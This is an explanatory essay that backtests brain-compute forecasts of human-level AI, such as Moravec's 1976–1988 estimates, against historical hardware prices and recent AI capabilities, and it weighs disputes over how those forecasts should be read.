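# What brain-compute AI forecasts would have predicted in 1980, 1995 and 2010

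## How the calculation works and how to test it on the past

A brain-compute forecast predicts when human-level artificial intelligence will arrive by estimating when computing power comparable to the human brain's, or to what it took to produce a brain, will become affordable. The best-known examples come from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Each estimated how much computing a brain does per second, plotted how much computing a fixed sum of money had bought in past years, and extended the line until it reached the brain estimate.

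Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, concluded that human-level AI is disproportionately likely to arrive around the time hardware matches the brain's computing power. In Grace's account, at one extreme the brain might run on fairly simple algorithms, which someone would discover soon after computers became powerful enough. At the other, it might depend on undiscovered algorithms that no amount of hardware could replace. Most possibilities lie somewhere between.

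The obvious objection is that a computer also needs software. Carlsmith (2020) points out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that Moravec and Kurzweil both knew this and had further arguments to address it. Yudkowsky (2021) goes further in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* and denies that the method could ever have yielded a date.

People have been making these forecasts long enough that we can now check them. A backtest runs a forecasting method using only the information available at a past date (the run date) and compares the output with what happened.

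### The formula

The calculation needs an estimate of the brain's computing, a price trend for hardware and a budget. Together they give the crossing date, the year in which the budget buys a brain's worth of computing:

crossing date = run date + T × log₂(B / (c × M))

B is the number of operations the brain performs each second. M is the budget in dollars, c is the number of operations per second that one dollar buys at the run date, and T is the time in years that c takes to double. At the run date the budget buys c × M operations per second, and t years later it buys c × M × 2^(t/T). Setting this equal to B and solving for t gives the formula t = T × log₂(B / (c × M)). A negative t means that the budget could already buy B operations per second before the run date.

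Recent figures make a convenient example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI computing, calculated that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. Bit-operations count each operation once for every bit in the numbers involved, so for 16-bit arithmetic we divide by 16 and get c = 8.75 × 10¹⁰. The same data put T at 1.7 years. Let B be 10¹⁵ and M be $1,000. The budget then buys 8.75 × 10¹³ operations per second, which is too little by a factor of 11.4. Closing that gap takes 3.5 doublings, or six years, and the crossing date falls around the start of 2032. (Epoch AI priced the chip or module without the server around it and took speeds from specification sheets. If a working machine costs twice as much for the same speed, the date slips by one doubling.)

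A tenfold error in B, c or M moves the crossing date by about 3.3 × T years, because a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3). That is about five years if computing per dollar doubles every 18 months, or 5.6 years with Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years.

This makes the method look insensitive to errors. In Yudkowsky's dialogue essay, an imaginary Moravec says in 1988 that two order-of-magnitude errors in the same direction would shift the answer by only about seven years. That is true if the doubling time is about a year, but with a doubling time of 18 months the shift is ten years.

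An error in T, by contrast, matters more when more doublings remain, because the wait is T multiplied by the number of doublings. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years. In the example above, that gives a wait of five to eight years. If B is 10¹⁷, it gives a wait of 14 to 23 years. The choice of computers to plot can matter even more. Grace cites a 2008 projection by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of when $1 million would buy the 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) needed for a simulation. Extrapolating supercomputer prices gave 2019, and extrapolating ordinary retail computer prices gave 2042.

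### Estimating what the brain does

No instrument can measure B directly, so the most common approach is to estimate it by counting the brain's parts and multiplying. Carlsmith's version, summarized in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), starts with roughly 10¹¹ neurons. They send each other electrical pulses, called spikes, across 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, called synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second. If the effect of each of these spikes takes between 1 and 100 floating-point calculations to model, the estimate for the brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

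Every number in that chain is open to dispute. Carlsmith's firing rate is lower than the one many other estimates use, and a rate ten times higher would raise the answer tenfold. The calculation also leaves out the brain's many slower chemical signals, on the guess that they matter but take little compute to model. One detailed neural-network model of a single neuron could imply as much as 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The true figure could also be lower, because neurons are noisy and redundant, and modelling each of them may be unnecessary.

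The other common approach starts with a part of the nervous system whose job a computer can already do and scales up to the whole brain. Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which he estimated at 10⁹ calculations per second. The scaling factor is between 10³ and 10⁶, depending on whether the retina and brain are compared by mass, volume, energy use or number of cells and synapses. Carlsmith calculates that this gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and it does much more. Recent neural networks that predict the retina's output use roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and scaling those up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. It is unclear how much of that computation the job requires and how much reflects how engineers built the networks.

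Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These are estimates of how much compute is enough, which may be more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by counting the bricks in the only existing one. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

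Recent estimates are mostly close to earlier ones. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, raises it to about 3 × 10¹⁶ on the grounds that the brain is unusually efficient, and allows for an error of two orders of magnitude either way. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, gives the range in the literature as 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and says the question has "no canonical answer".

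Broader surveys find much wider ranges. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published figures from 10¹² to 10²⁸. Much of that spread comes from including estimates of the computing needed to copy a brain's biology rather than to match its abilities. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls the hardware needs of such a copy radically uncertain, because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy must include, and repeats a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰.

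Converted into time at an 18-month doubling, Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ covers 20 years. The full list of published figures covers 80.

### Running a brain and producing one

All of these figures are run-time anchors, which are requirements set by the computing a brain does each second. A machine that meets one could run a human-level program if it were given one. In machine learning, producing the program takes far more computation than running it, since training a system means running it a vast number of times. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP) to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. A training anchor is a requirement set by that larger total, so it is measured in FLOP rather than FLOP/s. One way to estimate it is from a human lifetime. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 years,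 or about a billion seconds, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Other estimates use the computation needed to train a brain-sized neural network, or the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, which the 2020 biological anchors report put at around 10⁴¹ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's summary of it. The formula works as before once B becomes a total and c becomes the total number of operations a dollar buys, but the date it gives has a different meaning. Training one giant model is a brute-force way to get AI, and a cheaper way may turn up first. The summary therefore describes the result as a "soft upper bound", a date by which the event should probably have happened because at least one costly route would be affordable.

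### Rules for a fair backtest

The inputs are so flexible that someone who already knows the answer can get almost any date from them. A backtest is useful only if the person running it can't choose the inputs freely.

The first requirement is that every input, including the price trend, was in print by the run date. The date can change the trend a lot. In Epoch AI's chip data, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, so a forecaster who fitted a line to those months alone would have found a doubling time of about 12 years. Eighteen months later, a new generation of chips had come to dominate the market, and the same series gave a doubling time of 1.7 years. A mid-2024 run can't use the later figure, even though it is better.

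The same discipline applies to brain estimates. A backtest for 1980 should not use a figure from 2020, or pick whichever estimate in the old literature comes closest to the truth. If several estimates were current, the backtest should report the range. A forecast published at the time is better than any reconstruction, because its author made every choice without knowing the outcome.

Some later knowledge is harder to keep out, such as which kinds of AI ended up working and which kinds of computer they ran on. A smaller problem is that older forecasts use millions of instructions per second (MIPS), while newer ones use FLOP/s. Grace converted Moravec's 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. With an 18-month doubling time, confusing the two units shifts the forecast date by less than three years.

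The calculation needs a rule for the budget, fixed before anyone computes a date, because measurement can't settle how much someone would spend. Moravec expected humanlike machines when hardware with the computing power of a brain cost about $1,000. He reasoned that nobody would waste a machine costing tens of millions of dollars on work that any person can do. Grace thought someone would build one by the time the hardware cost about $1 million, since a computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker at around $50 an hour is worth roughly that much. This difference in budget alone could move the forecast date by more than a decade. A government might pay far more than either figure. The biological anchors report let spending on a single training run rise to 1% of the largest economy's GDP, citing projects like the Manhattan Project as precedents.

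The table applies the formula to the end-of-2025 chip figures, with three budgets and four values of B.

| Budget | B = 10¹³ | B = 10¹⁵ | B = 10¹⁷ | B = 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (a personal machine) | already crossed | 2032 | 2043 | 2066 |
| $1 million | already crossed | already crossed | 2026 | 2049 |
| $1 billion (a large supercomputer or national project) | already crossed | already crossed | already crossed | 2032 |

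Going from the top row to the bottom moves the crossing date by 34 years, more than most disagreements about the brain would move it. A crossing date is therefore almost meaningless without a stated budget. Omitting the budget also lets a forecaster who was wrong about the supercomputer claim afterward that the $1,000 machine was what counted.

### What counts as a hit

A brain-compute forecast makes two predictions, and they need separate scores.

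The hardware date is easy to check. Given B and M, either a machine that fast was on sale at that price in the stated year or it was not. By Carlsmith's figures, the Fugaku supercomputer ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020 and cost about $1 billion, while a single V100 graphics chip reached up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for about $10,000. Fugaku was therefore about 400 times faster than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, and the V100 was still too slow by a factor of ten. This check does not test whether B was right, so a forecaster could predict the speed of computers perfectly and still be wrong about brains by a factor of a thousand.

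A computer also needs memory, and a machine can reach the brain's supposed speed without having enough memory to use it. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the leading Japanese supercomputer of 2004 with El Capitan, an American machine of 2024. Processing speed rose about 42,400-fold between them, but memory rose only 540-fold.

The capability date is harder to score because it depends on what counts as human-level AI, which people still disagree about as of December 2026.

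AI can do some things well beyond the ability of almost any human. In November 2026 it produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) says that this proof and a report on AI speeding up AI research spooked many people in the industry. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) gives two results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

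The same model is much less impressive at office work. The AGI Society's review also lists scores of 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra can work alone for about 12 hours on tasks it completes half the time, but only 70 minutes if the required success rate is 80%, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Astra invents useful notation while solving a problem and then loses it, so nothing builds up from one task to the next. The article also mentions a small San Francisco shop managed solely by an AI, which fell behind on the rent, approved time off indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

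Some researchers call this human-level. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I do think we're there" about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for AI with human-like breadth, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had arrived. The AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found that specialists disagree. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that AGI came with the first large language models, a view he and Peter Norvig argued for in a 2023 essay. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, replies that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, uses Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative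 spark.

We score each forecast against a loose and a strict definition of human-level AI. Under the loose definition, it is a machine that can take on an open-ended range of intellectual tasks. Such a machine arrived at some point between 2023 and 2026. The strict definition requires a machine that can dependably do whatever intellectual work a person can, learning as it goes, and none exists yet. A forecast of 2010 is too early under both definitions. A forecast of the mid-2020s is about right under the loose definition and too early under the strict one, though nobody can yet measure by how much.

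## The 1980 run: human equivalence within ten years

The mathematician Alan Turing made a forerunner of brain-compute forecasts, based on the brain's storage capacity rather than its speed. Turing (1950) expected that in about fifty years a computer with around 10⁹ binary digits of storage would do well at the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine. After five minutes, the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling which was which. Estimates of the brain's storage at the time ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing preferred the low end, guessed that most of it held visual impressions, and thought 10⁹ would be enough for the game. The computer then running at Manchester had about 165,000. He was more worried about programming than speed, because the parts of a computer most like nerve cells already worked about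 a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people could write 10⁹ digits in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He assumed the fifty years in this calculation rather than deriving it, and he used no price trend. He was right about storage, since larger computer systems had several billion bits by 1995, according to Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), but in 2000 no program could play the game nearly as well as he had predicted.

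A generation after Turing, Moravec decided that computers lacked speed. As a student at Stanford, he was writing a program to steer a vehicle around obstacles using a television camera, and it took several minutes to process each frame. Moravec (1976) estimated in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that AI researchers' computers were between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow to match people at the things people do most naturally, such as seeing and hearing. He thought the gap could close in ten years. The first version of the essay, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, dates from May 1976 and the last revision from 1978, so it can serve as the forecast for the 1980 run without reconstruction.

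### Two routes to a factor of a million

Moravec used two methods to compare the brain with the PDP-10, which was then the standard computer in AI laboratories and ran about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS).

One estimate started from vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated its signal as a million-pixel image that changes ten times a second. He took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as detecting edges, on the whole image. If every layer does as much computation as the retina, the visual system performs 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 of these operations a second. A carefully hand-written PDP-10 program took 160 seconds to perform one, so the visual system was 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million times faster. Moravec then divided by ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every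 part of every picture, which left about 100,000 PDP-10s for vision alone. *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) treats the visual cortex as a tenth of the brain, which brings the estimate for the whole brain back to a million PDP-10s.

Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers might already be fast enough if someone programmed them well. McCarthy (1976) pointed out in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* that the vision estimate could be tested. If seeing takes a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A slow machine ought to be able to demonstrate human vision slowly, but nobody had done it.

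The revised essay has a partial answer in a passage that the May version lacks. Moravec wrote that he often had to run his program on tens of pictures before he could see the effect of a change, and that many promising ideas would have made it another 10 or 100 times slower. On this account, the shortage of computing power hindered finding the right program more than running it. That seems a fair reply to the point about slow demonstrations, but the estimate of a million PDP-10s covers only running the program, and Moravec had no estimate of the computing needed to find it.

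The other route did without vision altogether. Moravec defined the compute power of any device as

compute power = log₂ N / t

where N is the number of equally likely states the device could move to next and t is the time the move takes. The answer is in bits per second, and a completely predictable object scores zero. In one microsecond a PDP-10 can execute one of 2⁵ instructions, using one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That makes 5 + 4 + 18 = 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. Many of those possibilities lead to the same result, though, because the order of the instructions often makes no difference. Moravec allowed for this by subtracting log₂(1,000,000!), which is about 18.5 million and covers all the orders in which a second's worth of instructions could run. That left 8.5 × 10⁶ bits per second. For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each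 either firing or not firing and each able to switch once a millisecond, which gives 40 × 10¹² bits per second.

The ratio is 4.7 million, which Moravec rounded to "about a million". A bigger problem is that he counted every switch in the brain but, for the computer, only what its instructions allow. He also calculated that a processor with 100,000 components, each switching in a ten-millionth of a second, would have a compute power of 10¹² bits per second if an engineer were free to rewire it, which would put the brain only 40 times ahead. Moravec kept the larger gap because rewiring a machine for each new task would take far too long. That is sensible, but the agreement between his two estimates therefore depends partly on how he chose to count.

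A million PDP-10s carry out 10¹² instructions per second. More than forty years later, Carlsmith published a range for the brain that starts at 10 times that figure and has a central estimate of 1,000 times it.

### From transistor prices to a date

In Moravec's records, the price of a transistor fell from $100 in 1951 to a twentieth of a cent in 1976. It therefore fell 200,000-fold in 25 years, or by a factor of ten every 4.7 years. Moravec put the rate at a factor of ten every five years, so the formula for the crossing date uses a doubling time of 18 months.

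Moravec expected computing to become a hundred times cheaper in the next five years and ten times cheaper in the five after that, rather than simply continuing along that line. Manufacturers were starting to put microprocessors into stoves, washing machines and televisions, with cars soon to follow, and he thought such mass markets could cut prices a hundredfold in five years. He gave transistor radios in the early 1960s as a precedent. The prices on his own chart fall more slowly, from $10 in 1957 to 8 cents in 1965, a factor of 125 in eight years.

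Moravec based his starting price on the LSI-11, a small computer that sold in bulk for under $500. With another $500 of memory, it would be "somewhat less powerful" than a PDP-10. A million of these machines, the equivalent of a human brain, would cost $1 billion. If prices fell a thousandfold in ten years, the same computing power would cost $1 million by 1986, or by 1988 if the ten years run from the revised text. After another 15 years, it would cost as much as a pocket calculator. Moravec also described a network for connecting a million processors, which he expected to cost no more than the processors.

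All of this concerns hardware. To predict thinking machines, Moravec also asked the reader to suppose that software would keep pace. He was optimistic because intelligence had evolved independently in octopuses, birds and mammals, which suggested that it was not very hard to construct, and because bigger computers would make programming easier. He compared this to aviation, where "with enough power anything will fly" but early inventors without a strong engine had to get the aerodynamics almost perfect.

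The million-dollar machine arrives later under the steady trend than under the faster one. If $1,000 buys one PDP-10 in 1977, a billion-dollar machine is possible that year. A million-dollar machine needs a thousandfold fall in price, which takes 15 years, until 1992. A $1,000 machine needs a millionfold fall, which takes until 2007.

Moravec himself made a steady-trend forecast in *The Endless Frontier*, but he started from a different price. He used a $10 million supercomputer about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10, or $100,000 per PDP-10. At that price, matching a brain would cost $100 billion, which he called "an offer easily refused." He expected the cost of computing to fall 10,000-fold in 20 years, so that a $10 million machine would be powerful enough by the 21st century. The two starting prices differ by a factor of 100, although Moravec chose both within about two years. At the steady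 rate, that difference moves every crossing date by ten years.

The same article also derives a date from a loose analogy with evolution. Moravec observed that roughly 300 million years separated the first neurons from worms, worms from simple vertebrates, and simple vertebrates from people. Technology seemed to be taking similar steps every 30 years, with electronic switching by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980. The next step would bring "truly smart machines by 2010". That date was closer to the truth than the one the article carefully calculated from prices.

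### What the money actually bought

The best record of what scientists could buy comes from the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for high-performance computing. Until 2002 it had a category for performance per dollar. Entrants had to run real problems on real machines. Bell, Bailey and colleagues explain in *A look back on 30 years of the Gordon Bell Prize* that the rules kept out "stunt" machines, such as two used processors bought for a dollar, that would score well but be useless.

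*ACM Gordon Bell Prize Recognizes Top Accomplishments in Running Science Apps* (SC16, 2016) gives no price figure for the 1988 winner, but lists the 1989 winner at 400 million floating-point operations per second for each $1 million, on an oil reservoir simulation. The 1990 winner got 800 million, or 840 million according to Tech Monitor. These figures agree reasonably well with the prices of ordinary computers. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) put 1 MIPS at about $10,000 in the mid-1980s and $1,000 in 1990, so $1 million bought between 10⁸ and 10⁹ instructions per second in the years between.

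The essay needed 10¹². At the 1989 price, a million dollars bought 2,500 times too little.

The table shows when each budget reaches 10¹² operations per second according to the forecasts and the prize figures, counting the essay's ten years from 1977. The last column assumes that a buyer could have scaled a winning machine up or down at the same price per operation.

| Budget | Essay, with the faster price fall | Steady trend from $1,000 per PDP-10 | Steady trend from $100,000 per PDP-10 | What happened |
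|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1977 | 1977 | 1988 | 1990–1992 |
| $10 million | 1982 | 1987 | 1998 | 1998–1999 |
| $1 million | 1987 | 1992 | 2003 | 2000 |
| $1,000 | 2002 | 2007 | 2018 | between 2001 and 2020 |

The forecast that started from supercomputer prices did well. Two decades ahead, it predicted the date of the $10 million machine to within about a year, though its date for the $1 million machine was three years too late. The winning entry in 2000, a cluster of personal computers training a neural network, cost 92 cents per million operations per second, so $1 million would buy just over 10¹² operations per second.

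The trend was sound, and most of the essay's hardware error came from the starting price. By Moravec's later figures, 1 MIPS cost $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 in the middle of the decade and $1,000 in 1990. The price fell tenfold every five years, as the trend predicted, but it reached $1,000 13 years later than the 1977 date he had assumed. The LSI-11 price was for a bare processor bought in quantity. Even with the extra memory, and counting all of it in 16-bit words, the machine had about a sixteenth of the memory of the PDP-10 it was meant to replace.

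The shortfall of 2,500 therefore breaks down into a factor of about 100 from the starting price, a factor of 10 from a faster fall in price that did not happen, and a factor of 2.5 left over. Making up the shortfall would have taken 17 years at the steady rate, but it took 11 because computing per dollar nearly doubled every year in the 1990s.

Hardware explains only part of the miss. The essay pointed to human equivalence for $1 million by about 1988. The computing arrived in 2000, 12 years late, and AI that meets even the loose definition of human-level arrived no earlier than 2023. Something other than the price of computers must therefore explain at least 23 of the 35 years. One possibility is that Moravec's brain estimate was too low. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, it was too low by a factor of a thousand, which would account for 15 years at the steady rate. The other is that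 he was wrong to assume software would keep pace with hardware. The backtest can't separate the two, because either error would result in a fast computer that isn't intelligent.

### The forecast as Moravec remembered it

*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes these early forecasts differently. Moravec recalled estimating the brain at about 10¹² operations per second, a figure that others considered "horribly pessimistic" because the computers available to AI researchers had been stuck at 1 MIPS for 20 years. He first wrote this up in 1974. Intel had begun to sell a computer on a chip, and he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million of these chips within about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he could see that no such project was coming. He then thought an effort like the weapons laboratories' could produce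 a supercomputer with the necessary power in about 20 years.

The remembered forecasts predicted hardware well. At the 1989 prize-winning price, 10¹² operations per second would have cost $2.5 billion. The first prize-winning calculation to pass 10¹² operations per second ran in 1999, on a supercomputer at a weapons laboratory.

But Moravec was writing in 2004, knowing how things had turned out, and the essay gives a budget of $1 million where he remembered billions, so a backtest has to go by the essay. The 1978 article partly supports his memory. In it he wrote that the computing would be available "at great cost in a decade", and his forecast of a $10 million machine by the 21st century is close to the 20-year forecast he recalled.

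### Why AI researchers stayed at 1 MIPS

Few AI researchers in 1988 had a million dollars to spend on a computer anyway. Computing per dollar had been rising for decades, but the typical machine in an AI laboratory was hardly any faster than it had been in the 1960s. Moravec's accounts give roughly this sequence:

| Period | Typical machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | comparable to a supercomputer | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
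| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $500,000 to $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

*Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) attributes this to budgets per machine falling as fast as the price of computing. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American defence money gave AI researchers access to some of the world's largest computers. Military support dropped sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and laboratories spent most of the 1970s on ageing equipment. Funding recovered a little in the early 1980s, but by then many more groups were sharing it. Later in the decade, researchers could each have a workstation, and they liked not having to wait for a shared machine.

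M shrank as fast as c grew, so c × M stayed at about 10⁶ operations per second for 30 years. During that time the crossing date got no closer. A forecaster who fixes the budget in advance, as Moravec did, will miss this.

A few fields had access to more computing power. Computer manufacturers lent chess programmers their fastest machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily throughout. Oil companies and intelligence agencies could afford large computers of their own. After 1990 the price of a typical AI machine stopped falling and its speed rose rapidly, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Programs that could read text, recognise speech and drive long distances appeared in the same years, and Moravec took this as evidence that a lack of computing power had been holding AI back all along.

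The economist Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's argument in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), asking whose computer mattered. If progress depended on the typical researcher's machine, funders could speed it up enormously by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depended on the best machine available to anyone in the field, Moravec needed to show that the power of such machines had stalled too, and Hanson believed that some AI researchers had used the Connection Machine, a large parallel computer, before 1990. He also suspected that Moravec had picked favourable examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because those fields seemed to need fast computers, and had instead chosen problems that seemed to need a great deal of encoded knowledge, which faster hardware might do little to solve.

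Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money for a serious supercomputer, even if everyone had pooled their funds. He added, as a smaller reason, that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they didn't need one. Moravec had tried to run his robot program on a Connection Machine in 1992. Communication between its 4,096 small processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from the workstation already on his desk.

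Moravec also built a small model to answer the question about firing people. It assumes that human-level AI needs 10⁸ MIPS and that the price of computing halves every year. If 1,000 researchers are employed, each starting with a 100 MIPS workstation, the workstations become fast enough in year 20. If only ten remain, each using a supercomputer that costs $10 million a year, the machines are fast enough in year 14. Concentrating the money on a hundredth as many people therefore saves only six years, and Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error in the time. Hanson replied that the model still lacked the crucial part, a rule for how many trials success would take and how the number of researchers and the speed of their machines affect the rate of trials.

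Even without the stall, the essay's forecast would have missed its date. The calculation that won a prize for speed in 1988 ran at 10⁹ operations per second on a Cray supercomputer. That was a thousand times faster than the usual AI machine but still a thousand times slower than Moravec's estimate for the brain. Better funding could have given AI researchers a Cray, but a machine that matched the brain estimate would have cost billions of dollars at 1988 prices. By the middle of the decade Moravec had stopped expecting even a supercomputer for AI, and he began to redo his calculation for a $10,000 machine.

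## The 1988 run: whether Moravec predicted 2010 or 2030

Moravec published the new calculation in *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988), a popular book about the future of robots. Readers still disagree about whether his forecast was for 2010, which would make it wrong, or for around 2030, which is still a few years away.

### From the retina to a price

This time Moravec started from the retina, estimating that it detects edges and motion at 10⁹ operations per second. As he explained in 2004, he then scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations per second for the whole brain, ten times his figure from the 1970s. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) gives the same estimate in terms of the Cray 2, one of the fastest computers of the 1980s. One Cray 2 could do the work of a retina, and ten thousand could do the work of a brain.

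Moravec compared the brain with the retina by neuron count, which implies that the brain does 10,000 times as much computation. Other ways of comparing them could have led him to 10¹² or 10¹⁵ calculations per second instead of 10¹³. With an 18-month doubling time, the lower figure would make every crossing date five years earlier, and the higher one would make it ten years later.

Moravec traced the price of computation back to the punched-card machines of the late nineteenth century. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for *The New Yorker*, Leithauser (1989) quotes Moravec's finding that a dollar bought a trillion times as much computation as it had at the start of the twentieth century. Moravec wrote that if the improvement continued, a supercomputer costing $10 million would be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would be by 2030.

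The two dates are about 20 years apart and the budgets differ by a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings, which implies a doubling time of 18 months. A trillionfold gain over 88 years is one doubling every 2.2 years, and at that rate the $1,000 machine would arrive 29 years after the supercomputer. The dates therefore depend on prices continuing to fall faster than their average rate for the century.

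We can check the arithmetic against prices of the time. The 1989 Gordon Bell Prize winner delivered 4 × 10⁸ operations per second per $1 million. If that figure doubles every 18 months, the formula gives 10¹³ operations per second for $10 million in 2006 and for $1,000 in 2026. Both dates fit what Moravec wrote.

This extrapolation required no special knowledge. John McCarthy, Moravec's old adviser, read the manuscript for Harvard University Press. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (McCarthy, 1986), he told the publisher that the projections of computer speed were already well known, and in his notes he called them "rather dull, though not inaccurate." He did see wishful thinking in Moravec's ideas for building extremely small computers.

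### The disputed date

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the imaginary Moravec of 1988 says that strong AI should arrive "somewhere around 2010", because supercomputers will perform 10¹³ operations per second by then. Yudkowsky uses this as his first example of a failed brain-compute forecast.

Several readers objected in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the description uncharitable and thought it probably came from misreading the sentence about the $10 million supercomputer. From the surrounding text, he thought Moravec expected AI to transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. Another commenter passed on a reference to page 68 of the book and its heading, "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. On that account, the heading refers to intelligent machines and not only to hardware that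 could run them. A reader who went back and skimmed the book disagreed. He took the forty years to be a forecast of computing power on a personal computer, and found a separate suggestion that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years.

Yudkowsky replied that Moravec wrote about the subject again in 1998 and may have changed his forecast by then, after seeing little sign in ten years of the earlier one coming true. That is a reasonable warning against using the later book to interpret the earlier one. But Moravec (1998) also described the earlier forecast himself, writing in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* that *Mind Children* had "rescheduled" humanlike performance "for ten-thousand-dollar personal computers in forty years."

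The opening of *Mind Children* points to an even later date. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quotes its first sentence: "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years." That means by 2038, though such robots could exist for some years before they became common. On page 70, Moravec predicts that the robot working alongside people in half a century will reason far better than a human but see and move only about as well as one. Elsewhere he wrote only that machines would become as complex as ourselves "within the next century".

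The text therefore supports a forecast of about 2028 to 2030 for humanlike machines. The 2010 date is the forecast for a supercomputer with the computing power needed for a humanlike machine.

Yudkowsky's reading has some support. Moravec called 10¹³ operations per second the amount "required for a humanlike computer" and predicted that it would be on sale before 2010. Someone who expects AI as soon as anybody can afford the hardware should take the earlier date. Moravec had reasoned much like this in the 1970s, when he hoped for a crash program costing billions of dollars and later for a supercomputer costing millions.

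By the mid-1980s Moravec had given up hope of such a machine. For about thirty years, AI researchers' computers had become cheaper but not faster. In the 1998 preface he recalled thinking that this had to end eventually, since computing per dollar was still improving and the machines could only get so small. He meant the new calculation for the computers researchers would actually have. He could have been wrong about which budget mattered, but he had chosen the cheap machine before he wrote the book.

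The sentence in the book gives a price of $1,000, but Moravec later gave $10,000, both in the 1998 preface and in 2004, when he remembered forecasting a computer with the necessary power "by about 2020 or 2030". At the steady rate, a tenfold difference in budget changes the date by five years, so the discrepancy matters much less than the choice between a personal computer and a supercomputer.

### When the hardware arrived

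In a footnote about the supercomputer forecast, Yudkowsky writes that Moravec "just about nailed this part; the actual year was 2008." But supercomputers passed 10¹³ operations per second well before 2008. He may have been thinking of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a speed a hundred times higher, which the fastest supercomputer passed that year.

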